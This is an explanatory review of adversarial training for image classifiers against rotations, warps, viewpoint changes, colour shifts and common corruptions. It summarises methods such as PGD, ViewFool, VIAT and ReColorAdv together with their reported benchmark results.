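# Adversarial training against blur, colour, weather, geometric and perceptual perturbations of images

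## Adversarial training and the sets of images it searches

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning model reliable on altered inputs. At each training step, a search procedure looks for the alteration of the current example on which the model does worst, and the model learns from the altered example instead of the original. Researchers have developed the method mainly for image classifiers, which are neural networks that assign a picture a label such as "dog" or "lorry". A change to the pixel values too small for a person to notice can make these networks mislabel a picture they had labelled correctly. A picture altered in this way is called an adversarial example.

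Most adversarial training protects against these tiny changes. Photographs also vary because the camera tilts, the light turns yellow, fog comes down or the lens loses focus. These changes can alter every pixel value by a large amount and still leave the object easy to recognise. Other work therefore keeps the training method but replaces the tiny pixel changes with rotations, recolouring, lighting, blur and weather, with changes that a generative model has learned from data, or with every image that looks sufficiently like the original.

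### The min-max objective

Everything depends on which altered images the search may visit. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, call this collection the perturbation set S(x): the images that count as equivalent to the image x, and so should keep its label. The threat model is the rule that fixes S(x), whether for an attacker or for the training procedure. Given such a set, the goal of adversarial training fits on one line:

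$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in S(x)} L(\theta, x', y)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the network's adjustable weights, y for the correct label of x, and L for the loss, a number that grows as the network gives the correct label less probability. E is the average over images and their labels. The inner half, called the inner maximization, is an attack that holds the weights fixed and searches S(x) for the image with the highest loss. The outer half is ordinary training, but on the images that the attack finds. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) put adversarial training in this form in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, and they trace the form back through robust optimization to the statistician Abraham Wald.

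If the loss is small at the worst member of S(x), it is small at every member, so no permitted change can fool the network. The objective gives no guarantee for images outside S(x).

The usual way to carry out the inner maximization is projected gradient ascent. (The literature mostly says "projected gradient descent", or PGD, because ascending the loss is the same as descending its negative.) The search starts at a random point of S(x) and repeats one update:

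$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{S(x)}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

The gradient ∇L gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel value raises the loss. The update moves every value by a fixed amount α in that direction. If the new image is outside the permitted set, the projection Π returns it to the nearest permitted image. When the only rule is that no value may change by more than some limit, projecting means clipping each change to that limit. Mądry and colleagues took seven such steps per training image on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32 by 32 colour pictures in ten classes. Each step moved a value by 2 on a scale from 0 to 255, and the limit on the total change was 8.

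Gradient ascent is not guaranteed to find the true maximum, since the loss surface has many peaks and the ascent stops at whichever it reaches. Mądry and colleagues tested this by restarting the search from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of test images. The searches ended at different points with nearly the same loss. They conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. This is good evidence for the sets they studied, but it does not necessarily apply to sets of rotations or fog patterns, which involve other search methods.

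They rely on Danskin's theorem, a result in optimization, for the outer half. It implies that the gradient of the loss at the worst-case image can be used to update the weights to reduce the worst-case loss. Real networks don't meet the theorem's assumptions, because their loss is not smooth everywhere and the search finds only an approximate maximum, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in their experiments.

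The resulting CIFAR-10 network labelled 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, against 95.2% for a network trained in the ordinary way. Its accuracy was 56.1% under a one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps and 45.8% under twenty. Robust accuracy, the share of test images still classified correctly after a stated attack, therefore depends on the attack used. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) explain in *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, that an attack gives only an upper bound on the accuracy that holds over the whole set of permitted images, because a better search could lower the figure.

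### Three ways to specify the set

The oldest choice of S(x) is an Lp ball, which contains every image whose pixel difference from x has an Lp norm of at most a radius ε:

$$S(x) = \{x + \delta : \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon\}$$

The two most important norms are L-infinity and L2. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

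A parametric set starts instead from a transformation G that takes an image and a parameter d:

$$S(x) = \{G(x, d) : d \in D\}$$

Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, call d the nuisance parameter. For rotation, d is one number, the angle. For the background colour of a picture of a handwritten digit, it is three numbers, the amounts of red, green and blue. For fog, it might be a density. Some transformations have a formula, and others need a generative model trained on examples of the variation, which gives a learned perturbation set. In both cases the attacker searches over d, and G computes the pixels of the transformed image. Gradient ascent still works if G is differentiable, because the chain rule then gives the gradient with respect to d. The projection keeps d inside its permitted region D.

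As Robey and colleagues point out, the Lp ball is formally a special case in which G(x, d) = x + d and D is the ball itself. In practice, most parametric sets have few parameters, whereas the Lp ball has thousands even for a small colour image, one for each pixel value. Training on a parametric set also assumes that G is realistic. It can at best make the classifier's predictions stable under G over the region D, so whether they are also stable under real snow depends on how well G reproduces snow.

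The remaining option avoids naming a transformation and limits only how different two images may be:

$$S(x) = \{x' : \mathrm{dist}(x, x') \le \epsilon\}$$

If dist is an Lp norm, S(x) is the Lp ball again. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) considers an ideal dist that measures the difference a human observer perceives, so that S(x) would contain every change too slight to see, of whatever kind. Nobody can compute that distance, so the paper substitutes LPIPS, which compares a neural network's internal activations on the two images. The search is also harder, because there is no simple formula for projecting onto such a set.

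### One brightness change, measured two ways

An example shows why the choice matters. A 32 by 32 picture with three colour channels has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, here scaled from 0 to 1. Adding 0.1 to every value, as a slightly longer exposure might, makes the picture look a little brighter to a person but otherwise the same. If no value starts above 0.9, so that none is capped at 1, the new picture's L2 distance from the original is 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.5, and its L-infinity distance is 0.1, or 25.5/255.

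For their CIFAR-10 tests, Laidlaw and colleagues use an L2 radius of 1 and an L-infinity radius of 8/255. The brightened picture's distance from the original is more than five times the first radius and more than three times the second. RobustBench uses an even smaller L2 radius of 0.5. The example is not extreme. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, measured the brightness changes in a standard test set and found an average L2 distance of 2.26 at the mildest of five levels, already outside both L2 radii, and 12.95 at the strongest.

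Enlarging the ball to include the brightness change would also let in every other change with an L2 length of up to 5.5, because a ball has no preferred direction. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per value has the same L2 length as the brightness change. So does the difference between a low-contrast picture, whose values vary around their mean with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a blank rectangle of its average shade, which is again 0.1 × √3,072. A ball wide enough for a modest brightening is therefore also wide enough to erase the object in such a picture, so not every member of S(x) keeps its label. Mądry and colleagues make the corresponding point about L-infinity, where an attacker who may move each value by more than 0.5 can turn any picture a uniform grey.

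A parametric set can describe the same brightness change with one number. Let G(x, d) add d to every value in the image x, with d between −0.1 and 0.1. The resulting set is a line segment in a space of 3,072 dimensions and contains only recognisable, brightness-shifted copies of x. A warmer tint, which raises the red values and lowers the blue, lies off this line, so the training objective gives no guarantee about it.

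The example also helps make precise a common claim in this literature, that additive, norm-bounded changes cannot model lighting, weather or rotation. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) makes this claim, as Robey and colleagues did earlier. Any altered image is the original plus some difference, so these changes can be written as additive, but a bound loose enough to admit them also admits far too many others. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the norm ball as a threat model and not a complete theory of perceptual similarity. Mądry and colleagues had already named richer notions of similarity as a direction for future work.

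### The corruption benchmarks

To measure robustness to ordinary image damage, researchers mostly use two test sets from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. ImageNet-C applies 15 computer-generated corruptions to the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. CIFAR-10-C does the same for CIFAR-10. The corruptions fall into four categories:

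- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom blur
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each of the 15 corruptions comes at five severities, which makes 75 versions of the test set. Where possible, the corruption also varies between images at the same severity. For example, no two images have the same fog pattern.

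The original score sums a network's error on each corruption over the severities, divides that sum by the same sum for AlexNet, an older reference network, and averages the 15 ratios. Many later papers instead report accuracy averaged over corruptions and severities. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the 15 corruptions, and to say so clearly if they do. This matters for adversarial training with a fog or blur transformation, because a network trained on synthetic fog may score well on the benchmark's fog without being robust to corruptions it hasn't trained on, which is what they intended to test.

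*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), a forerunner of the ImageNet-C paper, reported that results on 32 by 32 images did not predict robustness on larger ones, so the many findings that rest on CIFAR-10-C alone may not hold for larger images. *SwordBench* (2026) uses ImageNet-C but leaves out the strongest corruptions, at severity 5, because they often hide the object, so the label may no longer apply.

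### Sampling a set and searching it

ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C test every network on the same corrupted images and average the results. Hendrycks and Dietterich call this average-case performance and distinguish it from worst-case performance, where an attacker chooses the alteration to suit the network under test. The two can differ greatly. If, for each picture, a classifier errs at one fog density in a hundred, its accuracy is 99% when the density is random and zero when an attacker picks it.

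Data augmentation trains a model on random members of S(x), while adversarial training searches S(x) for the worst member and trains on that. Wong and Kolter observe that adversarial training requires the set to contain something close to each real variation, and that data augmentation also requires the real variations to be likely to be drawn.

In high dimensions, random draws can miss most of a set. Gaussian noise added to thousands of pixel values almost always has nearly the same total length, so the noisy images lie on a thin shell around the original. Kireev and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on images with noise of standard deviation 0.05 and measured its loss at other noise levels. The loss was lowest just under 0.05 and rose at both higher and lower levels, even as the noise approached zero. Mixing clean images into each batch reduced the problem, and a network trained adversarially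 in a small L2 ball did not have it. With a single brightness parameter, the gap should be much narrower, since a few dozen random values of d already cover the segment well.

A model can be trained on one kind of perturbation and tested on others. Laidlaw and colleagues, for example, train on adversarial images found within a set perceptual distance of the originals, then test against other attacks and on the fixed corruptions of CIFAR-10-C. A gain against attacks does not imply a gain on fixed corruptions, or vice versa.

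### Does training on one set help outside it?

The guarantee of the min-max objective covers only images in S(x). Only experiments can show whether training also helps outside that set, and early evidence was mixed. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite work in which training on one type of blur did not carry over to other blurs, but Kireev and colleagues found that training within an L2 radius of 0.1 can help against corruptions more than ten times as far away.

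An image can fall outside the set searched in training because its fog is denser than the set allowed, because it is blurred when the set held only fog, or because it shows real fog on a real road. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) argues that deployed systems must cope with diverse, unknown and changing perturbations. It also cites an earlier finding that, for networks trained from scratch, robustness to synthetic corruptions correlates only weakly with robustness to natural shifts in the data. Good results on CIFAR-10-C, which uses synthetic corruptions, are therefore weak evidence of robustness on real roads.

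An experiment on this question needs a held-out family, which is a type of perturbation used only for testing. Choosing one takes care because families overlap. Kireev and colleagues note that training on Gaussian noise can also change results on the other noise corruptions, so removing only Gaussian noise from the test does not make the comparison fair.

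## Rotations, warps and changes of viewpoint

### One angle and two shifts

Three numbers describe how a slightly tilted, off-centre picture differs from a straight one: an angle θ and two shifts, δu sideways and δv up or down. With positions measured from the centre of the image, the transformation moves the pixel at (u, v) to a new position (u′, v′), where

$$u' = u\cos\theta - v\sin\theta + \delta u,\qquad v' = u\sin\theta + v\cos\theta + \delta v$$

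In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) studied this set on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees either way and shifts of roughly 10% of the image size, which is 3 pixels for CIFAR-10 and MNIST and 24 for ImageNet. Rotated positions rarely coincide with the pixel grid, so each new pixel is a weighted average of nearby pixels in the original image. Black pixels fill the corners that a rotation leaves empty.

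With only three parameters, an attacker can try a fine grid of combinations. Engstrom and colleagues tested 31 angles, two degrees apart, and five values of each shift, which makes 775 versions of every image. The attack succeeds if the network mislabels any of them. They compared this grid search with 200 steps of projected gradient ascent on the three parameters, with the worst of ten random draws, and with a single random draw. Networks trained in the ordinary way had these accuracies:

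| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random draw | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of ten random draws | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Grid search | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 200 gradient steps lowered accuracy about as much as one random draw, and ten random draws lowered it far more. To find out why, Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss of individual images against the angle and the sideways shift. The surfaces had many low local peaks, where gradient ascent gets stuck. MNIST had fewer peaks but large flat regions, where the gradient is of little use. Mądry and colleagues had not run into this problem in the L-infinity ball.

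The grid also leaves some rotations and shifts untested, so its figures are still upper bounds on accuracy over the whole set. On CIFAR-10, rotations reduce accuracy more than shifts do. Accuracy is 24.7% under a grid search over angles alone and 66.2% under one over shifts alone.

Rotating and shifting also push part of the picture out of the frame, which might alone explain the errors. Engstrom and colleagues placed the images on a larger black canvas so that nothing was lost, and retrained the networks on the padded images. Accuracy under the grid search was 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet, so cropping is not the main cause. The researchers assumed that the correct label stays the same over the whole range of rotations and shifts, and did not check this with human viewers. The assumption seems safe for most photographs at 30 degrees, but it would fail for a half turn, which turns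 a 6 into a 9.

### Training on the worst of ten draws

A grid search inside the training loop would multiply the training time by hundreds, and gradient ascent finds poor maxima. Engstrom and colleagues instead draw ten random transformations of each training image, run the network on all ten, and update the weights on the one with the highest loss. This makes training about six times slower. The comparison with ordinary training and with plain data augmentation, which uses one random draw per image, came out as follows:

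| Training | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, grid search | ImageNet, unaltered | ImageNet, grid search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.6% | 2.8% | 76.0% | 31.4% |
| One random draw | 90.0% | 58.9% | 66.0% | 32.9% |
| Worst of ten draws | 91.3% | 69.2% | 76.1% | 52.8% |

Worst-of-ten training lowered clean accuracy by 1.3 points on CIFAR-10 and did not reduce it on ImageNet. The L-infinity training of Mądry and colleagues lowered it by about eight points on CIFAR-10. On the small images, plain augmentation provided most of the robustness gain. On MNIST, for example, it reached 95.8% under the grid search, compared with 97.3% for worst-of-ten. But on ImageNet it raised robust accuracy by 1.5 points and lowered clean accuracy by ten. Engstrom and colleagues do not explain why the two methods differ so much in clean accuracy on ImageNet.

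They also had the network label several small random transformations of the input at test time and took the most frequent label. Combined with worst-of-ten training, this vote raised accuracy under the grid search to 56% on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, accuracy reached 82% with the training range widened to 40 degrees and 4 pixels.

Training in an Lp ball did not make networks robust to rotations and shifts. A CIFAR-10 network trained against an L-infinity attack kept 6.0% accuracy under the grid search, slightly more than the ordinary network's 2.8%. On MNIST, the L-infinity network kept only 1.2%, compared with 26.0% for the ordinary one. Engstrom and colleagues found that the losses in accuracy roughly added up when they combined pixel changes with rotations and shifts, and concluded that the two kinds of robustness are largely independent.

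One of their smaller experiments shows that the gains can depend on details of the transformation. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with random rotations and shifts, filling the empty corners with either black or a mirror image of the picture's edge. Under a grid search, the network trained with black corners had 59.9% accuracy when the attack also used black corners, but 40.6% when it used mirrored ones. The network trained with mirrored corners fell from 54.0% against mirrored corners to 41.5% against black ones. The angles and shifts were the same throughout, so the drops came from the filler pixels. Alternating between the two fillers in training mostly removed the drops, giving 57.0% against black corners and 52.6% against mirrored ones. These networks used plain augmentation, so the experiment doesn't show whether worst-of-ten training is as sensitive.

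An alternative to adversarial training for rotation is to design the network so that its internal features rotate along with the input. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* discusses such networks and cites evidence that they are significantly less vulnerable to geometric attacks. The designer has to know the transformation in advance and build the network around it, whereas adversarial training keeps the existing architecture and needs only a way to generate the altered images.

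### A displacement for every pixel

The set of possible perturbations is much larger if each pixel can move by its own amount. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, give every pixel of the new image a flow vector (Δu, Δv) that points to the place in the original from which it takes its colour. With two parameters per pixel, a CIFAR-10 image has 2,048 parameters and an image of 299 by 299 pixels has about 179,000.

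The flow vector usually points somewhere between four original pixels. If (uᵢ, vᵢ) is that place and N its four neighbours, bilinear resampling sets the new value to

$$x'_i=\sum_{q\in N}x_q\,\big(1-|u_i-u_q|\big)\big(1-|v_i-v_q|\big)$$

For example, at a point a quarter of a pixel to the right of an original pixel, the formula adds three quarters of that pixel's value to one quarter of its right-hand neighbour's. The result changes smoothly with the flow, so an optimizer can follow gradients from the network's output back to the displacements.

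Unlimited flow could scramble the picture completely. Instead of setting a bound, Xiao and colleagues add a penalty and look for the flow f that minimizes

$$L_{adv}(f)+\tau\sum_{p}\sum_{q\in N(p)}\sqrt{(\Delta u_p-\Delta u_q)^2+(\Delta v_p-\Delta v_q)^2}$$

The first term is positive until the network gives the highest score to a wrong class chosen by the attacker. The second grows when a pixel p moves differently from the pixels next to it. The weight τ, 0.05 in the main experiments, sets the balance between the two.

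This penalty is quite different from a norm of the pixel changes. Shifting the whole image by one pixel can produce a large L2 distance, but it adds nothing to the penalty because all the flow vectors are equal. Moving a single pixel away from its neighbours increases the penalty a lot. The attack searches for a smooth warp that fools the network, but the penalty sets no radius for that search. Without a separate limit on the flow, there is no fixed set S(x) over which to report robust accuracy or check whether every member keeps its label.

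The warps fooled two ordinary CIFAR-10 networks in 99.6% and 98.8% of attempts. On larger images, Xiao and colleagues showed 93 online workers an original and its warped copy side by side for two seconds and asked which looked more realistic. The workers chose the warped copy in 47.0% of 2,740 comparisons, where 50% would mean they could not tell the two apart. This is good evidence that the warps are hard to see, but the workers did not have to name the object, so the test does not show whether the warps preserve its label. That matters more for handwritten digits, because bending a stroke can make a different digit, and there Xiao and colleagues rely on how their examples look.

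Networks trained against pixel changes within an L-infinity ball resisted warps less well than pixel changes. On the larger of the two CIFAR-10 architectures, trained by the method of Mądry and colleagues, 31.6% of warps succeeded, compared with about 14% for two attacks on pixel values. On the smaller one, the figures were 49.2% and about 22%. Xiao and colleagues emphasize this gap, although 31.6% is also far below the 98.8% success rate on the undefended network. They do not make clear whether they computed the warps against the defended networks or reused warps made for the undefended ones. If they reused them, a direct attack would probably succeed more often. In a separate test of a defence that blurs the input, warps computed against the network and the blur together succeeded nearly every time.

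Xiao and colleagues did not train any network on warped images, so they did not measure how such training affects clean accuracy. Laidlaw and colleagues later included flow attacks in training.

### The camera's position as the parameter

A photograph of the front of a chair does not show its back, so no rule for moving pixels can turn one view into the other. Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2022), in *ViewFool*, get around this by building a three-dimensional model of each object from about 100 pictures taken from different sides. The model is a neural radiance field, or NeRF, a small network that takes a point in space and a viewing direction and returns a colour c and a density ρ. To compute one pixel, the renderer follows a ray from the camera through the scene and adds up the colours at points along it:

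$$C=\sum_{i}T_i\,\big(1-e^{-\rho_i \ell_i}\big)\,c_i,\qquad T_i=e^{-\sum_{j<i}\rho_j \ell_j}$$

Here ℓᵢ is the distance between neighbouring points. The factor in brackets is close to 1 where the material is dense, and Tᵢ is the share of light that gets past everything in front of point i.

The nuisance parameter v has six components, three for the camera's rotation and three for its position. Dong and colleagues allow a full turn around the object, 30 degrees either way for the second angle, 20 to 160 degrees for the third, and camera moves of up to one unit from a starting distance of four. They chose these bounds so that people could still recognize the pictures. That is harder to ensure here than with a 30-degree tilt, because many objects are difficult to name from behind or end-on.

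ViewFool searches for a probability distribution p over viewpoints instead of a single worst one:

$$\max_{p}\;\mathbb{E}_{v\sim p}\big[L(\theta,R(v),y)\big]+\lambda H(p)$$

R(v) is the rendered image, and the entropy H(p) measures how spread out the distribution is. Without the entropy term, the best distribution would collapse onto one viewpoint. That viewpoint might fool the network only because of a flaw in the rendering, and nobody could place a real camera exactly there. ViewFool uses a Gaussian distribution squeezed into the permitted ranges.

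The renderer is differentiable, but computing gradients through a whole 400 by 400 image would take more than 300 gigabytes of graphics memory. ViewFool therefore samples 50 viewpoints at each step, renders them, and moves the distribution towards those with a higher loss.

Dong and colleagues first tested ViewFool on 100 synthetic objects. ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, mislabelled 19% of the ordinary views, 54% of views drawn at random from the permitted range and 89% of those drawn from ViewFool's distribution. At the centre of that distribution, the classifier mislabelled 98% of the NeRF renderings and 91% of pictures made from the original 3D models, so rendering flaws did not cause most of the failures.

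They then photographed eight real objects with a phone, built a NeRF of each, and filmed each object from near the viewpoint ViewFool had found. ResNet-50 mislabelled at least 95% of the video frames for six of the objects and 81% for a seventh, one of two warplanes. It classified every frame of the orange correctly, presumably because an orange looks much the same from all sides. The objects sat on white paper, which made the scenes simpler than most photographs, but the attack also worked on four other objects without the paper, including a street sign and a traffic light outdoors.

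Dong and colleagues rendered 10,000 adversarial views of the 100 synthetic objects as a benchmark, ImageNet-V, and tested 40 classifiers on it. Most labelled 70 to 80% of ordinary views correctly, but none reached 50% on the adversarial ones. Even classifiers trained adversarially on pixel changes, or with augmentations designed for common corruptions, did poorly.

### Training on adversarial viewpoints

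Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023) turned the ViewFool attack into a training method, VIAT, in *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*. They report that an earlier attempt at adversarial training by Alcorn and colleagues, which used a conventional renderer, improved robustness only for objects seen in training. VIAT uses 1,000 synthetic objects from 100 ImageNet classes, with nine objects per class for training and one for testing.

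The loss over viewpoints has several separate peaks, as it does over rotations, and a single Gaussian tends to cover just one, so VIAT's search fits a mixture of 15 Gaussians to each object. To save time, it runs the full search once at the start, then updates only one randomly chosen object per class in each pass through the data. Half the time, it also draws an object's viewpoints from the distribution of another object in the same class, since a viewpoint that makes one sofa hard to recognize usually does the same for others. A faster type of NeRF cuts the rendering time. The classifier trains on the rendered views mixed with ordinary ImageNet pictures, at a ratio of 1 to 32.

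On the test objects, under the mixture attack, the results were:

| Training | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ResNet-50, attacked | ViT-B/16, ImageNet | ViT-B/16, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.6% | 9.0% | 92.9% | 29.1% |
| Random viewpoints | 85.8% | 33.5% | 92.8% | 67.3% |
| VIAT, single Gaussian | 85.7% | 58.8% | 92.7% | 82.0% |
| VIAT, mixture | 85.7% | 59.6% | 92.6% | 83.1% |

ViT-B/16 is a transformer classifier. Clean accuracy falls by at most 0.3 points, probably because ordinary pictures still make up nearly all of the training data. Searching for bad viewpoints gains 16 to 26 points over drawing viewpoints at random. The mixture beats the single Gaussian by only about one point in this test, but by three to five points under the original ViewFool attack.

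Ruan and colleagues also report that a VIAT-trained ViT-B/16 reached 75.5% on a larger benchmark, ImageNet-V+, where the best of 40 other classifiers reached 29.4%. This comparison overstates VIAT's advantage, because the benchmark appears to use the same 1,000 objects, and VIAT had trained on nine tenths of them.

*Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023), a longer version of the work, adds a way to certify robustness. The method bases the classifier's prediction on many random viewpoints around the given one, then computes a radius, in terms of the camera parameters, within which the prediction provably stays the same. The paper also reports that large vision-language models such as CLIP, often considered robust to unfamiliar images, perform poorly on adversarial viewpoints.

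The gains on real photographs are much smaller. On frames from Objectron, a collection of videos of everyday objects, VIAT raised ResNet-50's accuracy by between 0.5 points (shoes) and 5.5 points (cameras). On ObjectNet, whose photographs show household objects from unusual angles and against varied backgrounds, VIAT raised accuracy from 35.9% to 37.4%, while training on random viewpoints gave 36.0%. These tests use fixed photographs rather than the worst view of each object, so a gain of 50 points was unlikely. But VIAT also gained 1.5 points on ImageNet-R, which consists of paintings, toys and other renditions of objects, so even the small improvement on ObjectNet may be partly due to something other than viewpoint.

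## Colour, hue and lighting changes

Recolouring an image leaves every outline in place, unlike rotations and camera moves, which change where things appear. Most people would still recognise a car if it turned from red to yellow. The simplest sets of allowed recolourings have one or two parameters for the whole image, and the largest have tens of thousands.

### One hue shift for the whole image

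Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, based an attack on the human tendency to name things by shape rather than colour. They describe each pixel by its hue, saturation and value (HSV) instead of its red, green and blue amounts (RGB). Hue h is a position on the colour wheel, running from red at 0 through yellow, green and blue and back to red at 1. Saturation s is colourfulness, which is 0 for any grey. Value v is the largest of the three RGB amounts. The attack adds one number to every pixel's hue and another to every pixel's saturation:

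$$h'=(h+\delta_h)\bmod 1,\qquad s'=\mathrm{clip}(s+\delta_s,\,0,\,1),\qquad v'=v$$

A hue shift of one sixth, set by a single parameter, turns a pure red pixel, (1, 0, 0) in RGB, into yellow, (1, 1, 0). The green channel goes from 0 to 1, so the L-infinity distance is 1, the largest possible and about 32 times the usual radius of 8/255. The same shift turns the dull pink (0.6, 0.5, 0.5) into (0.6, 0.6, 0.5), a change of only 0.1, and leaves a grey pixel unchanged. In general, a hue shift can change a channel by at most the gap between the pixel's largest and smallest channels, so the same shift can change the colour of a red car a lot and the road beneath it very little.

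The attack tries up to 1,000 random pairs of hue and saturation shifts and stops when the network misclassifies the image. The hue can shift to any point on the colour wheel. Saturation shifts start near zero and grow with each try, so the attack tends to find images with mild saturation changes first. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the accuracy of VGG16, an ordinary classifier, from 93.6% to 5.7%. The first try, a random hue shift with saturation unchanged, made the network misclassify more than 14% of images. Mądry and colleagues' network, adversarially trained against L-infinity perturbations, did little better, falling from 87.3% to 8.4%.

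Adversarial training on small pixel changes may make a network depend more on colour. *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs* (2022) tested networks on pictures reduced to a flat rectangle of their average colour, and the adversarially trained networks labelled more of them correctly than ordinary networks did. Adding a coloured border five pixels wide, which covers less than 9% of an ImageNet picture, also lowered the adversarially trained networks' accuracy more than twice as much as that of ordinary networks. In the hue-rotation tests of *The Shape of Events* (2026), the adversarially trained network lost more accuracy than any other model. The paper suggests that such training suppresses fine texture cues and so makes the network rely more on the remaining colour cues. A network trained on stylized pictures, which had learned to rely on shape, was only about as stable under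 hue rotation as the baseline, so relying on shape evidently doesn't make a network ignore colour.

### Colour curves

Photographers usually adjust colour with curves, which map each old channel value to a new one. Zhao, Liu and Larson, in *Adversarial Color Enhancement*, turned this tool into an attack by optimizing the curves with gradient descent. Their extended version, *Adversarial Image Color Transformations in Explicit Color Filter Space* (2020), defines the set exactly and also trains on it. It divides the range from 0 to 1 into K equal pieces and gives piece k a positive weight θₖ. A channel value x in piece k becomes

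$$F(x)=\frac{\theta_1+\dots+\theta_{k-1}+(Kx-k+1)\,\theta_k}{\theta_1+\dots+\theta_K}$$

Equal weights leave the image unchanged. With two pieces and weights of 1 and 0.5, a value of 0.25 becomes 0.33, 0.5 becomes 0.67 and 0.75 becomes 0.83, which lightens the middle tones. Each weight must lie between 1/K and ε/K, so the steepest piece of a curve is at most ε times as steep as the shallowest. The main experiments use 64 pieces for each of the three channels, or 192 parameters.

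The curve maps 0 to 0 and 1 to 1 and rises in between, whatever the weights. It therefore cannot change a pure red pixel, while a hue shift can give that pixel any hue. Curves can also tint a grey pixel, which a hue shift does not change.

The rule that the curve must rise also limits the attacker. *ALA* (2022) applies a similar curve to lightness. It reports a success rate about 10% below that of comparable attacks and attributes the gap mainly to this rule. Its stronger version drops the rule, so a dark part of the picture may come out lighter than a bright part, which no change of exposure can cause.

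Gradient ascent works well on colour curves, although it did badly on rotations. Zhao and colleagues found it much stronger than random search, even when random search had ten times as many tries. Their results also show that a network can stay fairly accurate under filters people use and still fail on nearly every image when an attacker adjusts the curve. Two popular Instagram filters reduced a classifier's accuracy from 95.1% to 86.2% and 87.8%. When the attack searched for curves close to the same two styles, accuracy fell to 8.7% and 8.5%.

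### One function for every colour

A colour curve treats red, green and blue separately. ReColorAdv, the attack introduced in *Functional Adversarial Attacks* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019), instead uses a single function f to map each whole colour to a new colour, so two pixels that start with the same colour must end with the same colour.

ReColorAdv stores f as a grid of points in colour space, with a new colour for each point. A colour between grid points gets a weighted average of the values at the eight corners around it. In RGB, the grid has 25 points along each axis, or 15,625 points with three numbers each. No channel may change by more than 0.1, or about 25/255. This is three times the usual L-infinity radius, which Laidlaw and Feizi justify by noting that uniform changes are harder to see. Within that bound, the attack looks for the function that minimizes

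$$L_{adv}(f)+\lambda\sum_{g}\sum_{g'\in N(g)}\big\|(f(g)-g)-(f(g')-g')\big\|_2$$

The first term rewards fooling the network. The second is the smoothness penalty that Xiao and colleagues apply to their warps, with the same weight of 0.05. Here, though, the neighbours g and g′ are similar colours instead of adjacent pixels. For example, shifting green one way and yellow-green another increases the penalty a lot.

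Laidlaw and Feizi prefer to run the attack in CIELUV, a colour space that separates brightness from colour and in which the distance between two colours roughly matches how different they look. Their grid in this space has 16 levels of brightness and 32 levels along each of the other two axes. With a finer brightness grid, the attack sometimes made the light parts of a white car green and the dark parts purple. They also tried HSV, but the conversion from RGB is hard to differentiate.

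The RGB grid has 46,875 parameters, about 15 times as many as a CIFAR-10 picture has pixel values. Pixels with clearly different colours can therefore change almost independently, and the grid and the penalty link only pixels of similar colour. On such small pictures, the set of allowed changes is more like a wide L-infinity ball with some extra constraints than a hue shift.

On CIFAR-10, ReColorAdv reduced an ordinary network's accuracy from 92.2% to 3.0% in CIELUV and to 5.9% in RGB. A network that converted every picture to grey before classifying it still fell from 88.3% to 4.1%, so the attack can do nearly all its damage through brightness alone. Zhao and colleagues found something similar on larger images, where ReColorAdv survived conversion to grey better than three other colour attacks.

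Laidlaw and Feizi also prove that recolouring followed by small pixel changes can produce images that neither can produce alone. For example, recolouring might be allowed to darken a grey picture by up to 20%, and pixel changes to move each value by up to 0.03. If the whole picture is darkened by 20% and one pixel is then lightened by 0.03, another pixel that began at 0.5 has moved by 0.1, which is too far for pixel changes alone. Recolouring alone can't produce the picture either, because no single darkening factor matches the lightened pixel and the rest. Later composite attacks chain hue, saturation, brightness and contrast changes in a similar way.

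### Training on recoloured images

Hosseini and Poovendran trained a VGG16 network on original images and copies with randomly shifted colours. Its accuracy under their attack was 69.1%, up from 5.7% without this training, while its clean accuracy fell from 93.6% to 89.9%. The training was data augmentation and did not search for harmful shifts, but the attack at test time did, using 1,000 draws. That should cover a two-parameter set fairly well, so 69.1% is probably close to the true worst-case accuracy.

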